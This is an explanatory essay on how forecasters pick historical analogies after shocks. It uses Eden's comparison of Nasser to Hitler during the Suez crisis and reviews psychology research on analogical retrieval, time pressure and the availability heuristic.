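# How forecasters choose historical analogies after surprising events, and how often the analogies fail

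## What forecasting by analogy is, and the ways it can fail

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how a new situation will turn out from how a similar earlier one did. People often do this in everyday life, and it is common in government. About a third of the testimony at the US Senate hearing on the country's first development-aid programme rested on analogies, according to a count that Green and Armstrong (2004) cite in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*.

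Forecasting by analogy matters most after a shock, an event to which most informed forecasters had given a low probability. A shock leaves people without a working forecast, and the quickest way to make a new one is to use a past event that looks like the new one. The new situation, whose outcome nobody yet knows, is called the target, and the past event is called the source, or precedent.

Making the forecast takes three steps. First, the forecaster recalls a source. This step, called retrieval, happens before anyone judges whether the source fits. The forecaster then works out a mapping, a list of which elements of the source and target correspond, matching one leader to another, for example, or one broken treaty to another. Finally, the forecaster predicts that the target will end the way the source did.

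Two events have surface similarity when their actors, objects, places or settings are alike, and structural similarity when their causes and relations are alike. A bank run and a rush for the doors of a burning theatre look very different, but they are structurally similar because each person's exit gives the others a reason to hurry. Structural similarity is the better reason to expect the same outcome, though surface similarities tend to come to mind first.

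### Eden, Nasser and the 1930s

On 26 July 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt announced that his government was nationalising the Suez Canal Company, the largely French- and British-owned firm that ran the canal. Roughly half of Western Europe's oil came through the canal. The news surprised governments. CVCE's *The Suez Crisis* lists a recollection from twenty years later in which Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister in 1956, describes the surprise in French political circles.

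Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had been foreign secretary in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from this part of western Germany, but they met no resistance. In 1938, at Munich, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. By the 1950s politicians commonly treated these events as a single precedent.

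Eden was not the only one to make the comparison. A week after the announcement, the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, his chief opponent, told the Commons that Nasser's conduct was "exactly the same that we encountered from Mussolini and Hitler", according to Hansard (1956), the official report of Parliament. At first Eden preferred the comparison with Mussolini. In a letter of 5 August to the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis*, he wrote that he had "never thought Nasser a Hitler" because "he has no warlike people behind him", but that the parallel with Mussolini was close. By September he was comparing Nasser to Hitler. In a letter quoted in Mumford (2015), *Parallels, prescience and the past*, he told Eisenhower that Hitler had risen by a series of planned moves that Western Europe excused, and that the canal was Nasser's "opening gambit".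 Eden added that the argument for waiting for proof of Nasser's intentions was the same one that had prevailed in 1936.

Set out as a list, the mapping looks like this:

| Source: the 1930s | Target: Suez, 1956 |
|---|---|
| Hitler (in August, Mussolini) | Nasser |
| German troops enter the Rhineland | Egypt takes over the canal company |
| Treaties of Versailles and Locarno | The 1888 convention on free passage, and the company's concession, which had twelve years to run |
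| Governments that tolerated the move | Britain, France and the United States, if they accept the seizure |
| Further moves, each from a stronger position | Subversion in other Arab states and the loss of friendly governments there |
| The subjugation of Europe and a world war | The end of Western influence in the Arab countries, with Western Europe's living standards at Nasser's mercy |

In the debate of 12 September recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1956), Eden said there was no doubt that an unchecked act of force "will lead to others". His claim went beyond surface likeness because he also gave a mechanism, in which resources drain away, friends desert, and the capacity to resist shrinks.

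The forecast was also that early resistance would stop Nasser. The 1930s provide no outcome to base this prediction on, because nobody resisted Hitler in 1936. Anyone who used the analogy to recommend force was relying on a guess that a firm response then would have prevented the war.

Eden made other predictions alongside the analogy. On 27 July he told Eisenhower that the Egyptians completely lacked the technical qualifications to manage the canal. On 2 August he told the Commons that Egypt could not compensate the shareholders and also develop the canal and build its dam at Aswan, because compensation would cost about £70 million and the canal's net revenue was only about £10 million a year.

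Britain and France then made a secret agreement with Israel, which invaded Egypt on 29 October. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields two days later, and troops landed at Port Said on 5 November. The two governments had agreed to stop by 7 November, with sterling under pressure and the US government hostile. Nasser blocked the canal, several European countries rationed petrol, and Eden resigned on 9 January 1957. The canal reopened in April, still under Egyptian control.

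Nasser kept the canal, so the first half of Eden's forecast can be roughly tested. No war of conquest followed, nor anything on the scale of 1939. The side predictions also did badly. When 93 of the old company's pilots walked out in mid-September, Egypt had 65 left, only 33 of them with experience of Suez. Time's *Foreign News* reported that they took a convoy of 13 ships out of Port Said within hours and brought another of 29 through on schedule, though in perfect weather. Six and a half years after the seizure, Time reported that 18,518 ships had used a wider and deeper canal in the past year. Hansard's *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement* records that Egypt agreed in April 1958 to pay the shareholders £E28.3 million. That was well under half of Eden's figure, although the company also kept its assets outside Egypt.

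Some of the evidence supports him. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2016) faults the Americans for underestimating Nasser's ambition to lead the Arab world and the extent of his relations with Moscow. Gaitskell had warned in August that the friendly government in Iraq might fall, and in July 1958 it did. But Britain had invaded Egypt by then, so nobody can say whether the Iraqi coup resulted from letting Nasser succeed or from attacking him.

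Eisenhower had forecast the opposite danger in his *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden* of 2 September. He wrote that force would unite the peoples of the Near East and North Africa against the West for a generation or longer, and would put Near Eastern oil at risk. His forecast was more accurate, at least on oil and on Nasser's standing. Gaitskell also opposed an attack, although he had drawn the same comparison as Eden, which shows that people can agree on an analogy and still disagree about what to do. Gaitskell's own forecasts were mixed. He was right that an attack would make the oil problem worse, but he also thought India might leave the Commonwealth and that Russian volunteers would probably come to Egypt's aid, and neither happened.

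### One case and many cases

An analogy draws on one past event, while a reference class is a set of past cases of the same kind as the event being forecast, chosen by a stated rule. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered the difference in 1976, while working with a small team on a curriculum in judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. As Green and Armstrong retell the story, he asked each member how many months the team would need to prepare its proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience of new curricula to think of comparable projects. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had eventually given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He also rated the present team as probably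 below average in resources and potential.

*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the original telling, in which these figures implied an even chance of failure and, if the team succeeded, seven to ten years to finish. The team stopped discussing the forecast and carried on. The work took eight years, more than three times the longest guess. Kahneman recalls in McKinsey Quarterly that by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the textbook was never used. He and Amos Tversky later named the two approaches the inside view, which starts from the particulars of the case, and the outside view, which starts from how similar cases went. The experienced colleague had taken the inside view like everyone else until Kahneman asked him about similar cases.

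If the man had recalled only one project, that analogy could have given the team at most one duration. The class of projects gave a range of durations and, more usefully, a chance of never finishing, which people miss when they think only of completed projects. The team's known weakness then justified raising that chance from 40% towards 50%.

This is still an anecdote. The base rate came from one man's memory, without a written list or a count of cases, and people tend to retell stories in which the ignored forecast comes true. The forecaster also chooses which class of events to use. Suez belongs both to the class of governments that took over a foreign-owned company and to the class of rulers who broke an agreement and kept the gains, and there is no reason to expect the two classes to have the same base rate.

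### Outcome failure and reasoning failure

A forecast by analogy can fail in two ways that people often confuse. An outcome failure occurs when the event the analogy implied does not happen. A reasoning failure occurs when the forecaster chooses the source badly, misremembers it or maps it wrongly onto the new case, whether or not the forecast comes true. If Kahneman's team had finished in three years, the seven-to-ten-year forecast would have been wrong even though no one had reasoned badly.

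An analogy can also be faulty regardless of what happens later. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and, by Green and Armstrong's account, looked no further. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude. But the reasoning was already faulty when the agency approved the refinery, because Milford Haven's record was too short to base a forecast on, and it would have been faulty even if the port had remained safe.

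Reasoning failures come in three kinds, and Suez has some of each.

An analogy can fail because the forecaster chose a bad source case. Hitler is an extreme case, so a forecaster who uses him as the comparison will tend to expect an extreme outcome. Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, argues that comparisons with Munich almost always mislead when Americans use them to justify force, because the United States has faced no threat of Hitler's scope since 1945. In *Half Circle* (1960), the politician Ian Gilmour described the same mistake before and after the war. He wrote that Neville Chamberlain had treated Hitler as a gentleman of the years before 1914, and that Eden then treated Nasser as Hitler.

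A less dramatic analogy was available. In 1951 Iran had also seized a foreign-run asset on its own soil when it nationalised its British-run oil industry, including the refinery at Abadan. Eden cited Abadan in his September speech, but only to show that an appeal to the United Nations Security Council could fail because of the veto. Even this limited use of the analogy failed, because on 2 November the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, demanded a ceasefire.

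An analogy can fail because the forecaster misremembers the earlier event. Eden's letter blamed the inaction of 1936 on a wish to wait until Hitler had shown his intentions. But the Foreign Office already expected Hitler to want the Rhineland, and Eden hoped to offer it to him in exchange for an air pact, according to RGS History's *The Foreign Secretaries (10): Sir Anthony Eden* (2018). The cabinet approved talks on 6 March, and German troops marched in the next day. On 9 March Eden told the Commons that he saw no threat of hostilities, according to *Mr Eden Speaks*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. He wrote in his memoirs that not one man in a thousand in Britain was then ready to join France in physical action. A forecaster who remembers 1936 as a simple loss of nerve will draw a simpler lesson from it than the events support.

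Any two cases differ, and most differences are harmless, but an analogy fails when the cases differ on something the forecast depends on. When Eden compared Nasser to Hitler, it didn't matter that Nasser was younger or that Egypt was hot. But Hitler's early gains led to later conquests because he had the German army, and Eden had conceded in August that Nasser had nothing like it. The Rhineland was also useful to Hitler whatever other countries did, whereas the canal earned Egypt money only if foreign ships kept using it, so Nasser had a strong reason to keep it open and well run.

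### Analogies meant to persuade

Some analogies serve to justify or explain a decision to others, not to forecast. Mumford uses a distinction between these and analogies that help people decide, and he places Eden's September letter in the first group, as an attempt to win American support for military action. Eden's messages to Eisenhower fit that reading. Within about five weeks he sent one letter denying that Nasser was a Hitler and another built on the comparison with Hitler. His message of 27 July, which said that Britain was ready to use force in the last resort, did not mention the 1930s. But in March, four months before the seizure, he had already warned Eisenhower against appeasing Nasser, so he did not invent the comparison after the seizure. He may well have believed it and also used it to persuade.

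A speaker can also choose a historical analogy to set expectations. According to Mumford, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the Gulf War as a model and turned to Vietnam because he wanted the public to prepare for a long war instead of a quick, spectacular strike. He was not predicting that the United States would lose.

Analogies used to persuade make it harder to count how often analogies fail. Scoring them all as forecasts would attribute predictions to people who made none, but excluding them all would omit explicit predictions like Eden's. The workable test is whether the speaker committed to an outcome that could fail to occur.

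## How memory supplies a precedent, and what haste changes

A forecaster can only judge the precedents that come to mind, and useful ones often don't. Gick and Holyoak demonstrated this in 1980 with a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy flesh in their path, and weaker rays do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) reports that about 10% of people normally find it, compared with about 30% of those who first read a story in which soldiers converge on a fort. When the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, about 75% found it. Most of those who failed without the hint had the story in memory and could use it, but didn't think of it.

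This was a failure of retrieval, and Gentner and her colleagues set out to learn which kinds of resemblance make retrieval succeed.

### The Karla the hawk experiments

In their first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 short stories, 18 of them test stories and 14 filler. Six to eight days later, the students read 18 new stories, each resembling one of the test stories, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. The new story served as the target of the analogy and the remembered story as its source.

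In one original, an old hawk named Karla sees a hunter shoot at her with arrows that have no feathers. He misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and offers him a few, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later each student read one of three variations:

- In the surface match, an eagle gives a sportsman some tail feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles. He shoots her anyway, and as she falls she sees her own feathers on the bolt. The characters, objects and single events resemble those of the Karla story, but the plot ends in betrayal.
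- In the analogy, a small country makes the world's smartest computers. A warlike neighbour fires missiles at it and misses. The country realises that the neighbour wants its computers and offers to sell some, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. There are no birds or hunters, but the same causes lead to the same result.
- In the events-only version, the country sells a computer to its neighbour in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway, with missiles that the computer guides. Only single events match the original, such as the attack and the promise.

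The students then rated each pair's soundness from 1 to 5, meaning how well someone could predict the second story from the first. Two follow-up experiments added other kinds of match.

| What the new story shared with the original | Recalled, experiment 1 | Recalled, experiment 2 | Recalled, experiment 3 | Soundness, experiment 1 | Soundness, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, events and causal structure | not tested | 56% | 62% | not tested | 4.41 |
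| Objects and events (surface match) | 78% | 53% | 52% | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| Events and causal structure (analogy) | 44% | 12% | 7% | 4.40 | 4.16 |
| Events only | 25% | 9% | not tested | 2.74 | 2.58 |
| Objects only | not tested | not tested | 17% | not tested | not tested |

In the first experiment, students recalled 78% of the originals when they read surface matches and only 44% when they read analogies. Yet they rated the surface matches 2.80 for soundness, hardly better than the 2.74 they gave to stories that shared only single events, while they rated the analogies 4.40. Across the pairs of stories, recall of the original did not correlate significantly with the rated soundness of the match. If forecasters' memories work the same way, how easily a precedent comes to mind is a very poor guide to whether it will predict anything.

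The low ratings for surface matches could have come from the instructions, which had warned students against superficial resemblance. Gentner and colleagues removed the warning for the second experiment, recruited separate people to do the rating, and got the same pattern. Adding a matching causal structure to a story that already had matching objects raised recall only from 53% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Recall of analogies fell from 44% to 12% after modest changes to the materials and a move to students at another university. The ranking of the match types looks dependable, but the individual percentages can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

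To test whether students had forgotten the plots, the team had 27 more students read the stories and, a week later, pick which of two new stories better matched one they had read. When the objects in both new stories matched the original, the students picked the one with the matching plot 82% of the time, so they had remembered the plots. When the objects in neither story matched, they picked the one with the matching plot only 55% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A story about countries and computers did not remind them of the story about the hawk, even though they remembered its plot.

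### A two-stage model of retrieval

Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) turned these findings into a computer model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". Working out whether two events share a causal structure takes a lot of computation, and doing it for everything a person remembers would take far too long. Counting shared features takes much less, so the model does that for all of memory and then examines the structure of only the few events with the highest counts.

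The model stores each event in memory as a structured description of who did what to whom and what caused what. Each description has a tally, called a content vector, of how often each kind of object, event and causal link occurs in it. The tally leaves out who did what to whom, so "Egypt attacks Israel" and "Israel attacks Egypt" have the same tally.

When a new event comes in, the model compares its tally with every tally in memory. It multiplies the two counts for each feature and adds up the products:

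score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Here a₁ is the number of times the first feature occurs in the new event, b₁ is the number of times it occurs in the remembered event, and so on for all n features. The model keeps the remembered event with the highest score and any others that score within 10% of it.

A simplified tally with made-up counts shows how a good analogy can drop out at this point. Suppose someone reads the Karla story for the first time and remembers both the eagle story and the computer story. Karla's tally has one each of bird, hunter, feathers, attack, transfer and promise, plus two causal links. The eagle story has the same six features and one causal link, so it scores 6 + (2 × 1) = 8. The computer story shares only the attack, the transfer and the promise but has both causal links, so it scores 3 + (2 × 2) = 7. The cut-off is 90% of the top score, or 7.2, so the computer story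 is excluded and the model never compares its structure with Karla's.

The events that survive go to a program called the structure-mapping engine, which produces the kind of mapping set out earlier for Suez. It pairs elements one to one, so one leader in the target cannot stand for two in the source. If it pairs two statements, it must also pair the things they are about. It scores matching chains of cause higher than the same number of isolated matches. Finally, it proposes whatever is in the source but missing from the target as an inference, and this inference becomes the forecast.

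People are good at this second stage once they have a source. Forbus and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Spellman and Holyoak asked people to map the Gulf War onto the Second World War, assuming that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler. Participants who matched President George H. W. Bush with Churchill also matched the United States with wartime Britain, and those who matched him with Roosevelt matched the United States with itself. Their mappings were coherent, but the experimenters had supplied the Hitler analogy, and coherence is not evidence that it was the right choice.

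The model reproduces the human ranking. Gentner and colleagues stored 36 stories in an early version and tested it with nine others. On average, 3.3 stories passed the feature count, and the model retrieved full matches most often, followed by surface matches, analogies and events-only matches. The test was modest because it used nine sets of stories and compared only the order of the results. The researchers also wrote the structured descriptions by hand, and the choice of what to write down affects what matches. Gentner and Forbus (2025) say that other programs have mostly supplied the engine's descriptions for the past two decades.

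If the model is roughly right, forecasters who examine precedents carefully can still choose a poor one, because careful examination only helps them choose among the precedents they have already recalled.

### The dispute over surface retrieval

Gentner (2025) lists people's tendency to recall analogies by surface features as one of three generalisations from 1980s research, in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*. Other psychologists think the early experiments exaggerated this tendency.

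In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) found that people can retrieve an analogy without help after several days. They recruited 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour puzzle and 10 whose textbooks left it out. Three to seven days after the first group had discussed the puzzle in class, both groups were asked how to repair a sealed lightbulb's broken filament with a laser, given that a beam strong enough to fuse the filament would shatter the glass. The experimenters did not mention the tumour puzzle. Of the students who had studied it, 81% suggested using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of the others.

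Lasers and X-rays are alike on the surface, so Holyoak and Koh next tried to separate the two kinds of similarity. They had other students read one of four versions of the lightbulb story and then try the tumour puzzle. The repair used either lasers or ultrasound, a surface difference. The obstacle was either fragile glass, which is like the healthy tissue in the tumour puzzle, or the lack of a strong enough machine, which changes the reason for using several beams. When both the instrument and the obstacle resembled those in the tumour puzzle, 69% of the students solved it without a hint. The figure was 38% when only the obstacle was similar, 33% when only the instrument was, and 13% when neither was.

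The two kinds of similarity mattered about equally for finding the solution unprompted, though this is a rough estimate because there were only about 16 students for each version. After a hint, the instrument made almost no difference (68% for lasers and 64% for ultrasound), but the obstacle still mattered (78% against 54%). This fits Gentner's view that surface features matter more for finding a source than for using it, but structure mattered much more for retrieval here than in her experiments. The results also mix retrieval with use, because a student who remembered the story but couldn't apply it counted as a failure.

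Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) went further in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, claiming that people usually recall structural matches over surface ones. In their three experiments, a new story resembled one earlier story only on the surface and another only in structure, and people recalled the structural match more often. The researchers object that the surface matches in older studies were never purely superficial. In both the Karla story and the eagle story, for example, a bird makes a deal with a hunter to save her life, and the plots diverge only at the end.

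Raynal, Clément and Sander later repeated the test with film in *The role of surface and structural similarities* (2024), showing six half-minute clips to 129 students in a Paris library. In one of the new clips the students saw next, a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her slice of cake and hands the slice to another guest so that she can take the last clean one herself. One of the earlier clips shared only the party and the cake, and another shared only the trick of passing off a spoiled item to get the last good one. The clip with the same trick came to mind more often.

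Researchers in Argentina replied with new experiments. Minervino's *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* reports two in which the surface matches had none of the target's plot. People still recalled these matches more often than analogies when the matches shared both objects and single events with the target. *A new experimental paradigm for an old problem*, which used a different design, also found that people retrieved surface matches far more often than distant analogies. Raynal and colleagues answer that even these surface matches may contain some shared plot, such as someone who has to pay for repairs and has little money. The two sides disagree partly about how to distinguish single events from plot. Two stories that share enough single events will usually share some causal structure too, so either side can interpret the result as support for its view.

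The newest evidence, from *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026), concerns people's own memories. In the study, 133 students read one-sentence anecdotes with familiar plots, such as pretending to like a gift, and reported up to three memories for each. Of the 502 memories, 319 shared both the setting and the full plot with the anecdote, and 59 shared only the full plot. The researchers then moved the plots to less usual settings, so that the unwanted gift became a pen instead of a sweater. This time 81 students reported 311 memories, of which 211 shared the full plot but not the setting, and only 16 shared the setting alone.

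These differences are large, and they come from memories of real life. But a sentence about an unwanted pen contains little except its plot, whereas news of a shock includes names, places and pictures. The film clips had plenty of visual detail, but they only partly address this concern because everyone already knows the tricks people play with cake.

Analogies that people produce for a purpose also seem to depend less on surface similarity. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar argued that passively reading stories in a laboratory leaves shallow memories, and that people with goals of their own look deeper. As Raynal and colleagues describe it, he and Isabelle Blanchette asked participants to imagine that a non-profit organisation had hired them to persuade the public and the government that a political strategy was right or wrong. Most of the participants' analogies came from outside politics and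 economics. Olguín and colleagues replied that the participants may have invented analogies instead of remembering them, and may have had few close cases in memory. The same researchers found that people who read about a stolen bicycle were more likely to remember the theft of a vehicle than the theft of a password.

Blanchette and Dunbar's participants were also trying to persuade, not to forecast, which is another reason not to apply the finding directly to forecasters.

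Raynal and Sander have since reviewed about a hundred studies and proposed a way to reconcile them. According to Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities*, people recall cases by their structure when a situation fits a familiar mental category, such as an excuse or a conflict, and by surface features when it doesn't. The strange plots in the older experiments would then explain much of the reliance on surface features they found. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and the Argentine experiments still don't fit it well.

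Both sides agree that surface features dominate recall when the structure of an event is unfamiliar. This is probably common after a shock, because surprising events often fit no category that forecasters use every day. Nasser's seizure of the canal was one exception. It surprised governments, but politicians in 1956 already had a category for a dictator who takes something by force while other countries hesitate. On the Geneva account, Eden would have recalled the 1930s because the seizure fit that pattern, which agrees with the mechanism he gave Parliament.

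Retrieval by category has its own bias, toward the examples most available in memory. When Raynal and colleagues gave 95 students only the name of a plot, the students recalled it in its usual setting far more often than in the less usual setting used in the earlier experiment.

### Seconds, workload and pressure

Psychologists have studied haste mostly at the scale of seconds. In a 1989 experiment that Gentner and colleagues cite, Ratcliff and McKoon had people read sentences and then decide whether test sentences were among them. People could recall which words they had read before they could recall how the words were related. They quickly rejected a sentence made of new words, but if they had read that Helen attracted Jeff, they needed about 700 milliseconds before they could reject the claim that Jeff attracted Helen.

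Goldstone and Medin (1994), in *Time Course of Comparison*, found the same order in judgements of similarity. They showed 33 students two scenes side by side. Each scene had two butterflies, which varied in their heads, tails, wings and bodies. The students had 1, 1.84 or 2.68 seconds to decide whether the two scenes contained the same butterflies. The more often they wrongly answered "same", the more similar the scenes must have looked. In some pairs of scenes, the shared features were on corresponding butterflies. In others they were misplaced, as when the spots on one butterfly reappeared on the wrong one. Two extra misplaced matches raised the error rate by 10 percentage points with the one-second limit but by only 4 with the longest limit, while matches in the right place had more effect when students had more time.

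A second experiment compared two kinds of scene. Some kept a feature that supported pairing both butterflies in one scene with the same butterfly in the other, while others kept a feature that supported a one-to-one pairing. With a one-second limit, students confused the first kind with the target more often than the second, by 21% to 18%. With the longest limit, they confused the first kind less often, by 3% to 5%. The gaps are small, but a process that counts features before it works out correspondences would produce this reversal.

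People working to a deadline may make more errors because they settle for less evidence, even if the two things they are comparing look no more alike than before. Hendrickson, Navarro and Donkin (2015), in *Quantifying the time course of similarity*, separated this effect from changes in how alike things look. They asked 249 people online to judge whether pairs of crosses, each made of four coloured squares, were identical, and told 116 of them to be fast and 133 to be accurate. They then fitted a standard model of quick decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The model has separate measures for how much evidence a person demands before answering and for how strongly the pair itself pushes towards "same" or "different", which is called the drift rate.

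People in a hurry demanded less evidence, as expected, but the drift rate changed too. When two of the four squares had swapped places, the evidence pointed to the correct answer for people who took their time and to the wrong one for people in a hurry, who did worse than chance. Haste had changed how similar the crosses looked, as well as how careful people were. This is better evidence than the original deadline experiments provided, although it still concerns only coloured squares and times of about one second.

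Hendrickson and colleagues also compared two ways that words can be related. "Dog" is related to "wolf" because they are the same kind of thing, and to "bone" because the two turn up together. Early in processing, the second kind of relation had the stronger influence. Nobody has shown that precedents behave like words, but if they do, a hurried forecaster might lean towards past events linked with the same place or people, and away from events of the same kind elsewhere.

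After a shock, a forecaster usually has more than a few seconds to think but may be short of attention. Patterson and Kurtz (2016), in *Performance Pressure and Comparison in Relational Category Learning*, summarise a 2000 study by Waltz and colleagues in which people who compared things while keeping other information in mind noticed fewer shared relations and more shared features. Cho, Holyoak and Cannon (2007), in *Analogical reasoning in working memory*, suggest why. They asked 67 students whether two pairs of cartoon figures stood in the same relation. When the students had to check three traits instead of one, their average time rose from 2.3 to 5.2 seconds and accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. Misleading traits also slowed them, and did so more when there were three traits to check. Combining relations and ignoring misleading features seem to draw on the same limited capacity, so a crisis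 with many striking but irrelevant resemblances may leave forecasters less of it for working out causes.

Pressure to perform can lower accuracy even without a time limit. Patterson and Kurtz taught 93 undergraduates to sort arrangements of rocks into types defined by relations, such as one rock resting on two others. All the students could take as long as they liked, but some also saw a running score and were told to get the highest percentage they could. This pressure lowered the accuracy of students who studied the arrangements one at a time, including on a later test with hanging mobiles that looked nothing like rocks. It did not hurt students who studied two examples of the same type side by side. The pressure was mild and the task was learning a new category, so the result is only weak evidence that comparing two past cases helps people keep track of relations when they feel they are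 being judged.

### From seconds to days

The laboratory findings do not directly show that a forecaster with two days will choose a worse precedent than one with two months. Two days is more than enough time to finish any comparison in these experiments. Most of the haste experiments showed people both items being compared at once, so they tested mapping but not the search of memory. The 1993 students mostly recalled surface matches even though nobody was rushing them, so superficial precedents can occur without haste.

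The findings carry over only if people accept an early source and spend most of the available time elaborating it. The cases already described offer some support for this. Gaitskell had a week before he compared Nasser with Hitler and Mussolini. By September, more than a month after the seizure, Eden had moved only from one dictator of the 1930s to another. The American officials who approved the refinery at Eastport faced no crisis and still stopped searching after one port. These cases suggest that people stop searching early whether or not they are in a hurry, which would make the time available less important than it seems.

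The other assumption is that a crisis acts like a memory load, because officials and commentators have to follow events, answer questions and defend positions while they think. This is plausible, and the experiments on load and pressure give it some support. But people who have days to think, unlike the students in the laboratory, can hear other precedents from colleagues and look up what happened in 1936 instead of relying on memory.

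Expertise might also affect how people find and check analogies. Holyoak and Koh predicted that experts would retrieve distant analogies better because they notice which features of a problem matter. Raynal and colleagues cite several studies in which experts did so when the two cases belonged to a category they knew. But in Novick's 1988 study of mathematicians, as Gentner and colleagues describe it, novices and experts alike often began by retrieving a problem that resembled the new one only on the surface, though the experts rejected it more quickly. Their knowledge seems to have helped them more in checking analogies than in finding them, and haste would cut the checking short.

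No expert in these studies worked under real time pressure or judged an event whose outcome was still unknown. Novick's mathematicians worked on the kind of problem they had trained for, with answers that could be checked. A specialist on Egypt in July 1956 knew the country and its president well but had no stock of similar seizures to practise on. To test the effect of haste directly, researchers could ask such specialists for precedents on the day of a surprise and again two weeks later, then have other judges rate how well each precedent's causes matched those of the new event.

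## Why recent, vivid and personally remembered events come to mind first

Resemblance to the target explains only part of what people recall. Some events come to mind easily whatever the target is, because they were recent, dramatic or personally experienced. People are more likely to draw analogies from these events, and may also think a repeat is likely because the events are easy to recall. Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind is called the availability heuristic.

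### Ease of recall as a guide to frequency

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of the consonants, and the median guess was that they appeared first twice as often as third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, and people seem to have taken this ease as a sign of frequency. Paying people for accurate answers did not help.

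Fame has a similar effect. People heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of them belonging to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. A separate group recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. If the same is true of events, one famous war will seem to represent more cases than several obscure ones.

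The outcome of a new crisis can't be counted the way letters and names can, so Tversky and Kahneman ended with a thought experiment. A clinician wonders whether a patient who says he is tired of life will attempt suicide. She may remember a single striking case and judge by how closely the new patient resembles it. Patients who attempted suicide are also easier to remember than equally depressed patients who didn't. She may notice that nearly all the suicidal patients she remembers were severely depressed and conclude that this depressed patient is in danger, although only a minority of depressed patients attempt suicide.

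Forecasters can make the same mistake. Someone who asked in 1956 which conquerors had begun with a small seizure would have thought of Hitler at once. It would have been more useful to ask how many rulers who made a small seizure went on to conquer anything, but the rulers who stopped there are easy to forget. Tversky and Kahneman had no data on political analysts, but they knew of no reason to think analysts were less prone to such errors.

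According to *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, concrete and vivid information often influences people more than it should, and they tend to disregard statistics that may be better evidence.

Availability could depend on how many examples people recall or on how easy it feels to recall them. People usually recall more examples when recall feels easy, but Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991. They asked some people to recall 6 occasions when they had behaved assertively and others to recall 12. The people who recalled 12 found the task harder and rated themselves as less assertive than the people who recalled 6. When the experimenters gave people another explanation for the difficulty, such as distracting music, the people who recalled 12 rated themselves as more assertive.

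By the same logic, a forecaster who thinks of one precedent immediately may feel more certain than one who struggles to list ten. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment was about how people saw themselves.

### Irrelevant reminders of Munich and Vietnam

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether an irrelevant reminder of a past event can change a judgement. In the first two studies in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

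In the third study, 42 political science undergraduates recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis. The descriptions contained incidental details that recalled either the period of the Munich Agreement or the Vietnam War. Reminders of the 1930s led to more interventionist advice. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) point out in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* that the students did not have to notice a resemblance for this to happen. However, the study was small, and because the crisis was invented, the students knew nothing else about it that could have outweighed the reminder.

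Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments on real events, with 1,282 participants in all, and found much weaker effects. In the first two, people read a short text that blamed the Second World War either on the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or on the appeasement of Germany at Munich in 1938. They then read a made-up newspaper article that described the United States as either uncompromising or conciliatory in its nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated how likely Iran was to use its programme for weapons. If the lessons carried over, readers of the Munich text should have been more worried by conciliation, and readers of the Versailles text by toughness. This effect was not significant across all participants in either experiment.

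The third experiment concerned Italy's part in the military campaign against the Islamic State. Some participants read that American airstrikes in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that the strikes had prevented a worse attack. The researchers report that the first group was significantly more pessimistic about the Italian campaign. But in their table of unadjusted averages the second group is more pessimistic, so this result should be treated with caution. The fourth experiment, which compared Catalonia's independence referendum with Kosovo's, found no effect.

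When the researchers pooled all four, the average effect of a historical lesson on predictions was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.24 for people who knew relatively little about the current situation and 0.06 for those who knew more.

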